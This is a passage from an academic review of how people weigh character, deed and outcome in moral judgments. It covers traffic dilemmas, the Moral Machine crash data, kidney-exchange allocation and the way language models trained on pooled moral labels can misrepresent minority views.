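Drivers' moral choices range from minor ones, such as speeding up at a yellow light, to life-and-death ones, such as deciding whom to hit when the brakes fail. If people follow rules when little is at stake and weigh outcomes when lives are, their judgments about drivers should change as the stakes rise. Researchers have mostly studied these judgments by estimating how much weight people give to each feature of a story.

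### Character, deed and outcome

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, people quickly evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and the consequences, then combine the three into a verdict. Virtue ethicists emphasize the agent, deontologists the deed, and consequentialists the consequences. The model predicts approval when all three are good and disapproval when all three are bad. When they conflict, the verdict depends on how much weight each carries, which researchers have to estimate from people's answers.

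The first tests, in *Deciphering moral intuition*, used two stories that did not involve driving. In one, the husband who might have syphilis either lies to his wife about it or tells her the truth. In the other, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane, and a martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and as a result everyone else on board either survives or dies. Participants rated what the man did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (absolutely acceptable). The table shows how many points the average rating rose when each feature changed from bad to good.

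| Story | Respondents | Character | Deed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband, all eight versions each | 525 | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Husband, one version each | 786 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Hijacking, one version each | 786 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

People's judgments depended most on the deed in the everyday story and on the outcome in the dramatic one. The same 786 people judged both stories, so different samples can't explain the change. On average, core deontology would fit the first story best and core consequentialism the second, as we would expect if the framework depends on the scenario.

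However, the bad outcome is a curable infection in the husband's story and five deaths in the hijacking, so someone who gave every harm a fixed weight would also react more strongly to the deaths. A pretest in which members of philosophy networks rated how bad each story's character, deed or outcome was allows a rough correction. The gap between the good and bad outcomes was 0.65 standard deviations for the husband and 1.02 for the hijacking, or about 1.6 times as large, while the effect on verdicts was 2.4 times as large. After each effect is divided by its gap, the deed still has the largest weight in the husband's story and the outcome still has the largest in the hijacking. The correction is rough because the pretest measured each gap relative to the spread of its own ratings, and those spreads may differ.

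The stories also differ in what causes the outcome. The instructor's act leads to the deaths, but the first story doesn't present the infection as a result of what the husband tells his wife. Anyone who judges acts by their results has a reason to count the deaths against the instructor and much less reason to count the infection against the lie. A single consequentialist principle could therefore give the outcome different weights in the two stories. With only one story at each level of stakes, the difference may have nothing to do with stakes. The researchers had written seven stories but dropped five after expert review and pretesting.

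The 786 participants also answered a questionnaire about which considerations matter to them in morality. In the hijacking, participants whose preference for consequentialist considerations was one standard deviation above average gave the outcome a weight of about 3.9, compared with about 3.0 for the average participant. In the husband's story, their weight was only 0.04 higher than average. This is at best suggestive evidence of a person-by-scenario interaction, in which a person's outlook matters in one story but not in the other, because the husband's story would show only a small difference even without one. If these participants gave every outcome about a third more weight, the expected difference there would be about 0.4, and the standard error of the estimate was about 0.2.

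The researchers tested 18 combinations of preference, feature and story, and two others were significant. People who cared more about virtue gave more weight to the husband's character. People who cared more about duties gave more weight to the outcome of the hijacking, which is unexpected if a preference for deontology makes people ignore outcomes. With 18 tests, about one should reach significance by chance.

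### A yellow light and a stop sign

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) applied the model to ordinary driving. In their intersection story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school when the light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In their dog story, a man who is either compassionate or resentful toward a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

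The 274 respondents had at least a master's degree in philosophy, so the study is only indirect evidence about lay intuitions. Pflanzer and colleagues chose philosophers, expecting them to have clear preferences among moral theories, which might affect the three weights.

In the intersection story, the average effects calculated from the reported ratings were about 2.4 points for character, 2.5 for the deed and 1.4 for the outcome, which counted least, as in the husband's story. A caring parent who sped up got almost the same rating as an abusive parent who stopped (4.6 and 4.7 out of 10). Stopping raised the rating by 3.2 points for a caring parent but only 1.8 for an abusive one, so the philosophers were not simply adding up separate scores for each feature.

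The study's "Framework" variable is based on the philosophers' ratings of 11 statements about what matters to them when they think about morality, such as whether people have good motives, respect their duties, or cause happiness or suffering. A clustering procedure sorted the philosophers into three groups whose members gave similar answers, and Pflanzer and colleagues named each group after a theory. They did not ask the philosophers which theory they accepted or infer one from their verdicts. The last three columns show each group's average agreement with the statements, from 1 to 7.

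| Group | Share | Character matters | Duties matter | Consequences matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtue ethics" | 58.0% | 6.02 | 5.47 | 5.93 |
| "Deontology" | 13.5% | 4.78 | 5.15 | 3.75 |
| "Utilitarianism" | 28.5% | 4.37 | 3.60 | 5.53 |

The "virtue ethicists" agreed more strongly with the statements about duties than the "deontologists" did, and more strongly with the statements about consequences than the "utilitarians" did, so they seem to be people who agree with most statements about morality.

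The groups did not differ significantly in the weights they gave to character, deed and outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that philosophers of every school may have the same intuitions about traffic. That may be true, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. The "deontology" group had only 37 people, fewer than five for each of the eight versions of a story. The researchers also ran a separate regression for each participant, but each person gave only two ratings, too few to determine three weights. The earlier study, which had 786 people and used continuous scores instead of groups, did find that preferences mattered in the hijacking scenario.

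### When a model fails in one story

Pflanzer and colleagues' model explained about 49% of the variance in ratings of the intersection story and about 8% in the dog story. It allowed a separate average for every combination of the eight versions and the three groups, or 24 averages for roughly 274 ratings. Such a model would explain about 8% of the variance (23/273) even if people had answered at random. Correcting for this, the model explained about 44% of the variance in the intersection story and essentially none in the dog story.

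The researchers then dropped the dog story and repeated their tests on the intersection story alone. The failure doesn't show that the philosophers changed framework, because no framework in the model predicted their ratings. A feature can have no effect on ratings because people give it no weight, or because they see little difference between its good and bad versions. Pflanzer and colleagues suspect the second. That is plausible for character, since a man's feelings about a stray dog reveal little about how he drives. It is less plausible for the deed and the outcome, because ignoring a stop sign and causing an accident are clearly worse than driving safely. A mistake in matching the ratings to the versions would produce the same result, so the raw data are worth checking for one. The researchers could also test whether the story conveyed the differences by asking other people how bad each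 version's driver, deed and outcome were, as they did for the husband and the hijacking.

The failure limits what the study can establish. When Pflanzer and colleagues analyzed both stories together, the effects of character, deed and outcome each depended significantly on the story. Those interactions follow automatically if all three factors affect ratings in one story and none does in the other, so they add little evidence for scenario-dependence. Without the dog story, the evidence that the model works for traffic comes from a single story about a yellow light.

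Pflanzer and colleagues raise a further problem, which also applies to the hijacking. Their stories describe what happened, not what the driver could have expected. A consequentialist who judges decisions by their foreseeable results would ignore whether a driver who sped up was lucky. The weight people give to the outcome may therefore partly reflect how much they blame drivers for bad luck, rather than a commitment to consequentialism.

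### Thirteen crashes

In the Moral Machine, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the user decides whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who will die in each case. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed answers from 2.3 million people.

A full session has 13 crashes. One is entirely random, and two focus on each of six contrasts: humans and pets, more and fewer characters, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit, and high and low social status. In a crash about gender, each woman is matched with a man on the other side, for example a female doctor with a male doctor. In a crash about numbers, one side has the same characters as the other plus at least one more. The program also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and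 colleagues calculate that this allows about 26 million different crashes.

For each of the nine features, the researchers estimated how much more often users spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other features. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old, so users choosing between the two would spare the young about 75% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing women, sparing pedestrians rather than passengers, and keeping the car on course were weak.

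These averages reveal little about frameworks, because each feature gets one weight for all crashes. A difference of about 0.5 in favor of the young could arise in at least three ways:

- Everyone spares the young about 75% of the time, whatever else is true of the crash.
- Half the users always spare the young, and the other half ignore age.
- Everyone always spares the young in half the crashes, such as those in which the young are crossing legally, and ignores age in the rest.

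The average is the same whether people share one imprecise rule, differ from one another, or follow a rule that depends on the crash. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that users could weigh all nine features or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car stay on course.

Other researchers have used the same data to look for more complex rules. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* compared models that give every character the same value, models that give each character its own value, and models that add moral principles. It then compared them with a neural network, a program that can learn patterns nobody specified. If the network predicts people's choices better, the simpler models are missing something. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, which found the special treatment of children who cross illegally, also tested a model that included every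 combination of two or three features. Such models can detect rules that vary from crash to crash, but they can't show whether someone who spares the larger group on the road would also push a man off a footbridge.

The website may have collected some of the data needed for that. The main analysis left out a separate "Classic" mode, which had three trolley dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. If enough people used both modes and the records link their answers, researchers could test whether the weight someone gives to the number of lives at stake in car crashes predicts their answer to the footbridge dilemma.

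### Countries and individuals

The averages can show how groups differ. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. People in more individualistic countries were more inclined to save the larger number. People in poorer countries and those with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

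These differences count against the idea that the problem alone determines the weights, since people around the world saw the same kinds of crashes. But they are differences in the strength of preferences, which can exist within the same ethical framework. A consequentialist in Japan and another in France could disagree about how much a child's life counts. The samples are also self-selected, and the kinds of people who take part may differ between countries. Awad and colleagues note that their respondents probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars more than the general population.

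Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to the choices of the 492,921 people who reported them. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women's preference was stronger. As with care and justice, small differences between demographic groups don't mean that individuals are alike.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* measured differences between individuals directly. It describes each crash by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old, female or doctors. Each person gives every feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the value of an outcome. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that the person will choose to swerve is

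P = 1 / (1 + exp(−U)).

When U is zero the person is equally likely to choose either, and when U is 2 the probability of swerving is about 88%.

The researchers fitted the model to the first eight answers from each person and tested it on the remaining five. Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model also uses other people's answers and the correlations between their weights. If people who strongly protect babies also tend to protect pregnant women, a person's answer about a baby helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

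The model predicted the remaining answers better than a version that gave everyone the same weights, and better than a version that estimated each person's weights without using anyone else's answers. Its advantage over the second version grew as the researchers raised the number of respondents from 4 to 128. The first comparison matters more here because it shows that individuals differ in a way that lasts at least through one session. But all 13 answers concern car crashes, so the result can't show whether those differences between people would stay the same in other kinds of scenarios.

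The time people took to answer suggests that many were weighing considerations against one another. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to judge crashes where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. Someone who always lets the car stay on course has no reason to hesitate more when the two sides are nearly equal in value.

### A third answer

Every user of the Moral Machine had to choose one side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that this hides a preference for treating people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. The others could also answer that the car should treat men's and women's lives equally,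 and 97.9% gave that answer.

If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 85.6% of people would choose women when forced to pick between women and men, and equality when that is an option. A single framework could produce both answers, because someone who thinks gender should not count may still need a tie-breaker when they have to pick. A forced choice between otherwise identical groups shows which way people lean but not how strongly, since a slight leaning and a firm conviction produce the same percentage.

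Participants preferred equal treatment on every feature that Bigman and Gray tested except the number of lives, which was one of eight. A single framework could explain why people seem egalitarian about gender but consequentialist about numbers, because a utilitarian who counts every life equally would ignore gender and save the larger group. Age is harder to explain this way, because a utilitarian who counts years of life would spare the young, yet about 80% of participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

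In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that the third could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", but that fewer people would then choose it. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection with a second study, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This answer still drew 92.6% of participants for gender and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. According to the reply, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions. The wording matters, but the second study also recruited its participants differently, which may explain some of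 the drop.

The reply also argues that users who thought gender should not count could have ignored it and decided by something else, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the average preference would have been close to zero. The two sets of results support this. People overwhelmingly chose to spare women in Bigman and Gray's forced question, where the groups differed only in gender, but preferred to spare them only weakly in the Moral Machine, where the groups usually differed in other ways too. By the same reasoning, the strong preference for sparing the young is harder to dismiss as a tie-breaker.

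After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could also state their preferences explicitly by setting a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for age, species, number of lives or obeying the law. Social status was the only clear mismatch, since users had favored high-status characters in the crashes but set the slider to equality. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on their crash decisions. People tend to stay near a starting point, and users may also have wanted to seem consistent with the choices they had just made.

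The reply leaves open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or bring out different parts of preferences that people haven't yet worked out. This is hard to settle partly because Bigman and Gray asked about general policies while the Moral Machine presented particular crashes, so the studies differed in more than their answer options. Researchers could give a random half of users a third button in each crash that makes the car choose by a coin toss, and state plainly that one group will die either way. If people pressed it when the choice was between a man and a woman but not between a child and an old man, they would be treating some differences as irrelevant and others as reasons, and the pattern could not be attributed to a missing option or a missing word.

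## Systems trained on lay judgments: kidney allocation and language models

Software already helps allocate kidneys for transplant. If designers want it to follow ordinary people's values, they have to turn people's moral judgments into numbers. Every way of doing this assumes something about how much those judgments depend on the person, the scenario or chance.

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find as many transplants as possible, and more than one set of trades can reach the maximum. Suppose Ann and her donor can trade with Ben and his donor, or with Carl and his, but not with both. Two patients get kidneys either way, and standard software chooses between Ben and Carl arbitrarily. In *Adapting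 a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used lay judgments to break such ties.

### Turning choices into weights

They first asked 100 people online which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age was the most popular attribute to consider (80 mentions for, 10 against), though the question had given age as an example. Health-related behavior such as drug use came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). The researchers gave each of these attributes two values, making eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

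To combine the answers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p(i). The probability that a respondent chooses patient i over patient j is

p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)].

They estimated the scores in two ways. The first method scores each patient separately, and the second gives each of the three attributes a fixed weight and calculates the scores from those weights. The published table appears to list some of the second method's scores beside the wrong patients, so the last column below puts them in the order the weights imply.

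| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Separate score | Score from three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.038 |
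| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Under the second method, being 70 divides a patient's score by about 11, heavy drinking divides it by 7.6, and a past cancer by 3.4. These three numbers nearly reproduce all eight separate scores, so the group as a whole seems to have used one simple rule. But the design could hardly have detected a more complicated rule. With only two ages, for example, nobody can tell whether people care about every year of age or only about whether a patient is elderly.

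As in Bigman and Gray's forced choices, the scores reflect how many people favor a patient but not how strongly. If everyone preferred the healthy young patient to the one with a past cancer, even only slightly, the ratio between their scores would be infinite. Freedman and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the scores that the healthy young patient matters more than four times as much as the one with a past cancer. In a simulation, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, and the algorithm matched almost the same kinds of patients.

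The researchers never let the weights reduce the number of transplants. If one set of trades would save three patients and another would save two with higher scores, the algorithm chooses the first. The respondents had compared only one patient with one other, so their answers gave no basis for weighing patients' scores against the number saved, and it was sensible not to extend them to that problem. But putting the number of transplants first is itself a moral rule, and a fairly consequentialist one, which the researchers took from existing practice without asking the respondents.

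Breaking ties can greatly affect an individual patient's chance of a match. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of pairs. The patient's age, drinking and cancer history made no difference under the standard algorithm, but under the new one, the most favored kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favored. Nearly all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these particular weights in a real exchange.

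### The same patients on another day

Freedman and colleagues' respondents saw each pair only once, so their answers can't show whether they would have chosen the same patient a day later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included 60 pairs, six of which appeared every time with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three repeated pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs.

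The lower figures suggest more consistency than there is, because a person's usual answer is simply the one she gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin each of the 20 times a pair appeared would, on average, give her "usual" answer 59% of the time. The rate at which two answers conflict is easier to interpret. The reported averages and spreads imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same controversial pair will differ about one time in five. In the retest of sacrificial dilemmas described earlier, 14% of ratings changed sides.

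Carelessness doesn't seem to explain people's unusual answers, since they took longer over them. For one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds on unusual answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. Answers changed most often when people's other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose one today and the other tomorrow, even if her weights stay fixed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls are also the most informative cases for learning a person's weights, so a designer most needs data from the cases where answers are least reliable.

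They also trained one model on all 60 of a person's answers from one session and another on all 60 from a different session, then had both predict every possible choice. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of choices, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%, which suggests that it hardly matters whose answers a system learns from.

That comparison probably understates how much people differ. The researchers compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, but compared people with themselves using models trained on a single session. Models trained on so few answers can disagree even when the person hasn't changed. When the researchers invented respondents who followed one rule perfectly, the models of their separate sessions agreed on only about 88% of choices. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within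 a person could therefore come from the method. It would be fairer to compare two people using one session from each.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight patient features and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, most often when several features favored each patient. Models of a person's sessions became slightly less alike as the time between the sessions increased (correlation −0.12).

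To find out who was changing, the researchers split the sample at the median on how consistently people answered the repeated pairs and on how similar the models of their sessions were. On both measures, 147 people fell in the steadier half and 153 in the less steady half. The steadier group tended to rely increasingly on the features that mattered most to them. The less steady group kept using many features, and the weights they gave them seemed to fluctuate.

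The evidence that these people's weights really changed is weaker than it appears. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and how far the weights had shifted. But their measure adds up every shift since the first session, so it can never fall. It would rise even if a person's true weights stayed the same and the estimates varied randomly around them.

If someone really does consider fewer features in the fifth session, she may be tired, or she may have worked out what she cares about. Keswani and colleagues would want a system to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes of the second kind, but they conclude that it can't tell them apart from choices alone.

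Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of five points, but only because it did worse for everybody. If everyone had the same weights, the pooled model should have benefited from seeing far more answers. The result therefore suggests that people weigh patients differently, and that these differences last from one answer to the next. The comparison is imperfect because the individual and pooled models were different kinds of network. It also covers only one type of problem, so someone's kidney weights may not predict how she would divide fruit or judge a man who skips a line.

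### What an accurate model can miss

A model can predict a person's moral choices perfectly and still not show which ethical framework they used. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Some thought a patient's past drinking should count because it might predict whether he would look after the new kidney, which is a consequentialist reason. Others held him responsible for what he had done. Both reasons produce a negative weight on drinking, so the weight doesn't show which reason a person had.

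Suppose a patient drank heavily for 20 years but has stopped for good, and his doctors are certain that the transplant will last as long as anyone else's. People who cared only about how long the kidney would last should no longer count the drinking against him, but people who hold him responsible for it still should. A model trained on ordinary cases would predict the same judgment for both groups and be wrong about one of them.

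Time on the waiting list was just as ambiguous. Participants variously took a long wait to mean that the patient needed a kidney urgently, that he had already suffered a lot on dialysis, or that it was his turn. Most people also combined several values. The same person might want the kidney to produce as many years of life as possible but refuse, out of fairness, to penalize patients for conditions beyond their control. No core framework fits such a person well, even within this one type of problem.

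Participants also described rules that can't be expressed by adding up weights. Half of them used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, on the grounds that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is left or two. Others cared about dependents only if they were young. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, apparently because explaining their view brought new reasons to mind.

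Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can learn such rules. It first converts each feature into points and then compares the two patients' totals. If h(k) is the rule for converting feature k, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σ h(k)(A) − Σ h(k)(B)])).

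In logistic regression, the standard model, every h(k) is a straight line, so a second child adds as many points as the first. In the new model, h(k) can be a curve or a step, and one feature can change how another converts into points.

The researchers tested both models on answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. The new model predicted 90% of choices in each, and the standard one predicted 90% and 89%. A threshold makes little difference to accuracy because few choices depend on it. If each patient is equally likely to have no, one or two dependents, only two of the nine combinations pair a patient who has one dependent with a patient who has two. In those pairs, a straight line gives the larger family a higher score and a threshold gives both the same score, but other features will often decide the choice anyway.

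The models differed more in what they revealed about how participants chose. In the new model of one participant's choices, a first dependent added many points and a second added few, and the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. As with age and lawfulness in the Moral Machine, a single conditional rule describes these choices, so they aren't evidence that the participant switched between frameworks.

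The new model correctly predicted 78% of this participant's choices and logistic regression 76%, a gap too small to show that the condition is real. A test on invented decision-makers, whose rules the researchers knew, gives better support for the model. In that test, the new model predicted 89% of choices and logistic regression 85%. In a worked example, the new model also recovered the thresholds the researchers had built in.

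### When the majority decides every label

A hospital could in principle give each doctor a model of her own judgments, but developers of general-purpose language models have more often pooled many people's answers. In an early example, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on crowdworkers' judgments about short descriptions of everyday behavior, so that it could judge new descriptions. Around the same time, Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its examples cover justice, duties, virtues, utility and commonsense morality, and the researchers left out examples on which people disagreed too much.

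Leaving out disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that could show which framework someone follows, because people often agree when the frameworks give the same answer. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studies of this kind found that models matched human preferences in clear cases, but in complex cases they were uncertain or exaggerated human biases.

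Keeping the disputed cases and giving each one the majority's answer creates a different problem. Suppose 100 people judge whether to push the man off the footbridge, and whether a charity should break its promise to one village to help many more people elsewhere. Each person applies a single framework to both cases. The contractualists refuse to push the man but accept breaking the promise, because they think the villagers couldn't reasonably object when others need the money so much more.

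| Framework | People | Push the man? | Break the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Deontology | 35 | No | No |
| Contractualism | 25 | No | Yes |
| Majority label | | No (60 to 40) | Yes (65 to 35) |

A model trained on the majority labels will answer against pushing the man and in favor of breaking the promise. Only 25 of the 100 people give both of these answers, and nobody in this population changes framework between the two cases. Someone studying the labels might still conclude that people switch from deontology in the bridge case to consequentialism in the promise case.

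The deontologists fare worst. If the dataset contains a thousand promises like this one, they object to breaking each one, and the label contradicts their judgment every time, whereas random errors would sometimes favor them. A model can reproduce the labels with 100% accuracy while its answers contradict the judgments of 35% of the population in all thousand cases.

Recording the percentages would show that a minority exists but not who belongs to it. The 35% could be the same 35 people in every case, or all 100 people could each object to 35% of the promises. The labels erase a consistent minority view only in the first case. A dataset has to record who gave each answer to distinguish the two. Boerstler and colleagues also warn that pooling can dilute minority opinions. In one of their controversial pairs, 52.9% of answers favored one patient, and they doubt that such a narrow majority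 means much when individuals are so changeable.

Economists have long had models for populations whose tastes vary. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) applies one such model, which grew out of research on car prices, to kidney exchange. The model can represent how people differ in the weight they give each consideration, but someone still has to decide how a shared system should handle their disagreements.

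In *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2023), Zhou and colleagues started from ethical theories instead of labels. They prompted language models to judge cases according to particular theories and examined how well the theories aligned with existing datasets. Such comparisons are useful for studying the labels, but they don't directly show how people reason. If utilitarian prompts reproduce one dataset better than another, the cause may be the type of problem, the people who supplied the labels, or the way the developers combined the answers. In the example above, a deontological prompt would match the footbridge labels and a utilitarian prompt would match the promise labels, even though no one in the example switches frameworks.

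MoralExceptQA, which Jin and colleagues introduced in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), tests whether language models can predict when people will allow someone to break a rule. It covers rules against cutting in line, interfering with other people's property and cannonballing into a swimming pool. People had already judged many of the reasons for cutting in line, so the test compares models' predictions with actual verdicts rather than a philosopher's answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* summarizes the result as a failure to apply rules flexibly in novel contexts. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do.

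### Sorting cases by how people judge them

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) try to learn from human answers which circumstances matter. They wrote 50 versions of each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. An online sample of 101 people responded to the cases with blame, support or a neutral answer. In one case, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The reported answers were 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support, which match three, four and ten people out of 17.

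Their program, COMETH, takes the cases about one act and sorts them into "contexts" in which people gave similar answers. To compare a new case with an existing context, it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ q(a) × ln[q(a) / c(a)].

Here q(a) is the share of people who gave answer a in the new case, and c(a) is the average share in the context. The farmer's case ended up in a context with 8.1% blame, 33.2% neutral and 58.7% support. The formula gives a divergence of about 0.06, below the program's limit of 0.12. If no existing context is within the limit, the program starts a new one. It later merges contexts that have become too similar.

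With so few judges per case, cases can look different by chance alone. If 17 people come from a population that matches a context exactly, their answers will still exceed the limit about one time in eight. Merging should correct many of these mistakes. When Morlat and colleagues gave the program noisy samples from a single distribution, it found only one context, as it should have.

A language model then describes what the cases in each context have in common, such as an armed attacker or a rural barn. COMETH uses these features to assign a case to a context and predict the most common answer. Its predictions matched the majority's answer in about 60% of cases, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked language models directly for a verdict. That is a very weak baseline, since guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time.

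COMETH groups cases by verdicts alone, so its contexts are also not evidence that people change ethical framework. It doesn't track individuals, so it would group two cases with 59% support together even if different people supported each one.

### Whether models shift where people do

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares how people and language models respond to the same changes in a story. The researchers started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can do some good by breaking a moral rule. They wrote up to three variations of each. One spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. The researchers gave each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers.

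Most models usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas. Nearly all models broke it more often in the variations, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that had followed the rule most strictly shifted about as much as the others.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Like the models, people shifted toward breaking the rule, by 12.2 points when someone close to them was involved, 10.5 when the story described suffering vividly, and 8.3 when it spelled out the consequences. For the models, consequences had the largest effect on average and relationships the smallest.

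It is more certain that these shifts go in the same direction than that they rank in this order by size. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 33 people read each version of each dilemma. The gap between 12.2 and 8.3 points could then have a standard error of nearly three points, so people's apparent preference for relationships over consequences may be due to chance.

A model's average shift can also match that of a group of people even when different dilemmas cause the two shifts. The researchers therefore checked whether the dilemmas that produced the largest shifts in people also produced the largest shifts in each model. They report the best-matching model from each of six developers.

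| Model | Same answer as people in the original | Match in shifts: consequences | Match in shifts: emotion | Match in shifts: relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

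The last three columns are rank correlations across dilemmas. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people least often in the original dilemmas but had the highest correlations for two of the three variations. A developer who tests a model only on fixed dilemmas could therefore choose one that responds to changes in a case quite differently from people. The individual correlations are less certain, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only three of the 18 do. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested.

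Each person read only one version of a dilemma, so the 12-point shift is a minimum for how many people would have changed their answer had they read another version. To compare people with the models, the researchers combined everyone's answers into a single "survey respondent", who may not resemble any actual person.

The shifts are also hard to interpret as changes of framework. Someone who breaks a rule for her daughter but not for a stranger may be a deontologist in both cases, if she recognizes special duties to family. She is not acting as a core consequentialist, who counts everyone's welfare equally. A model that copies her two answers could have learned the principle of special duties to family, or just an association between the word "daughter" and permission.

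In the same research, activation steering made models more or less sensitive to context. This technique finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies these shifts, then strengthens or weakens it while the model answers. Developers with access to that activity may therefore be able to adjust a model's sensitivity to context after training.

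## Whether a machine should copy the way people switch

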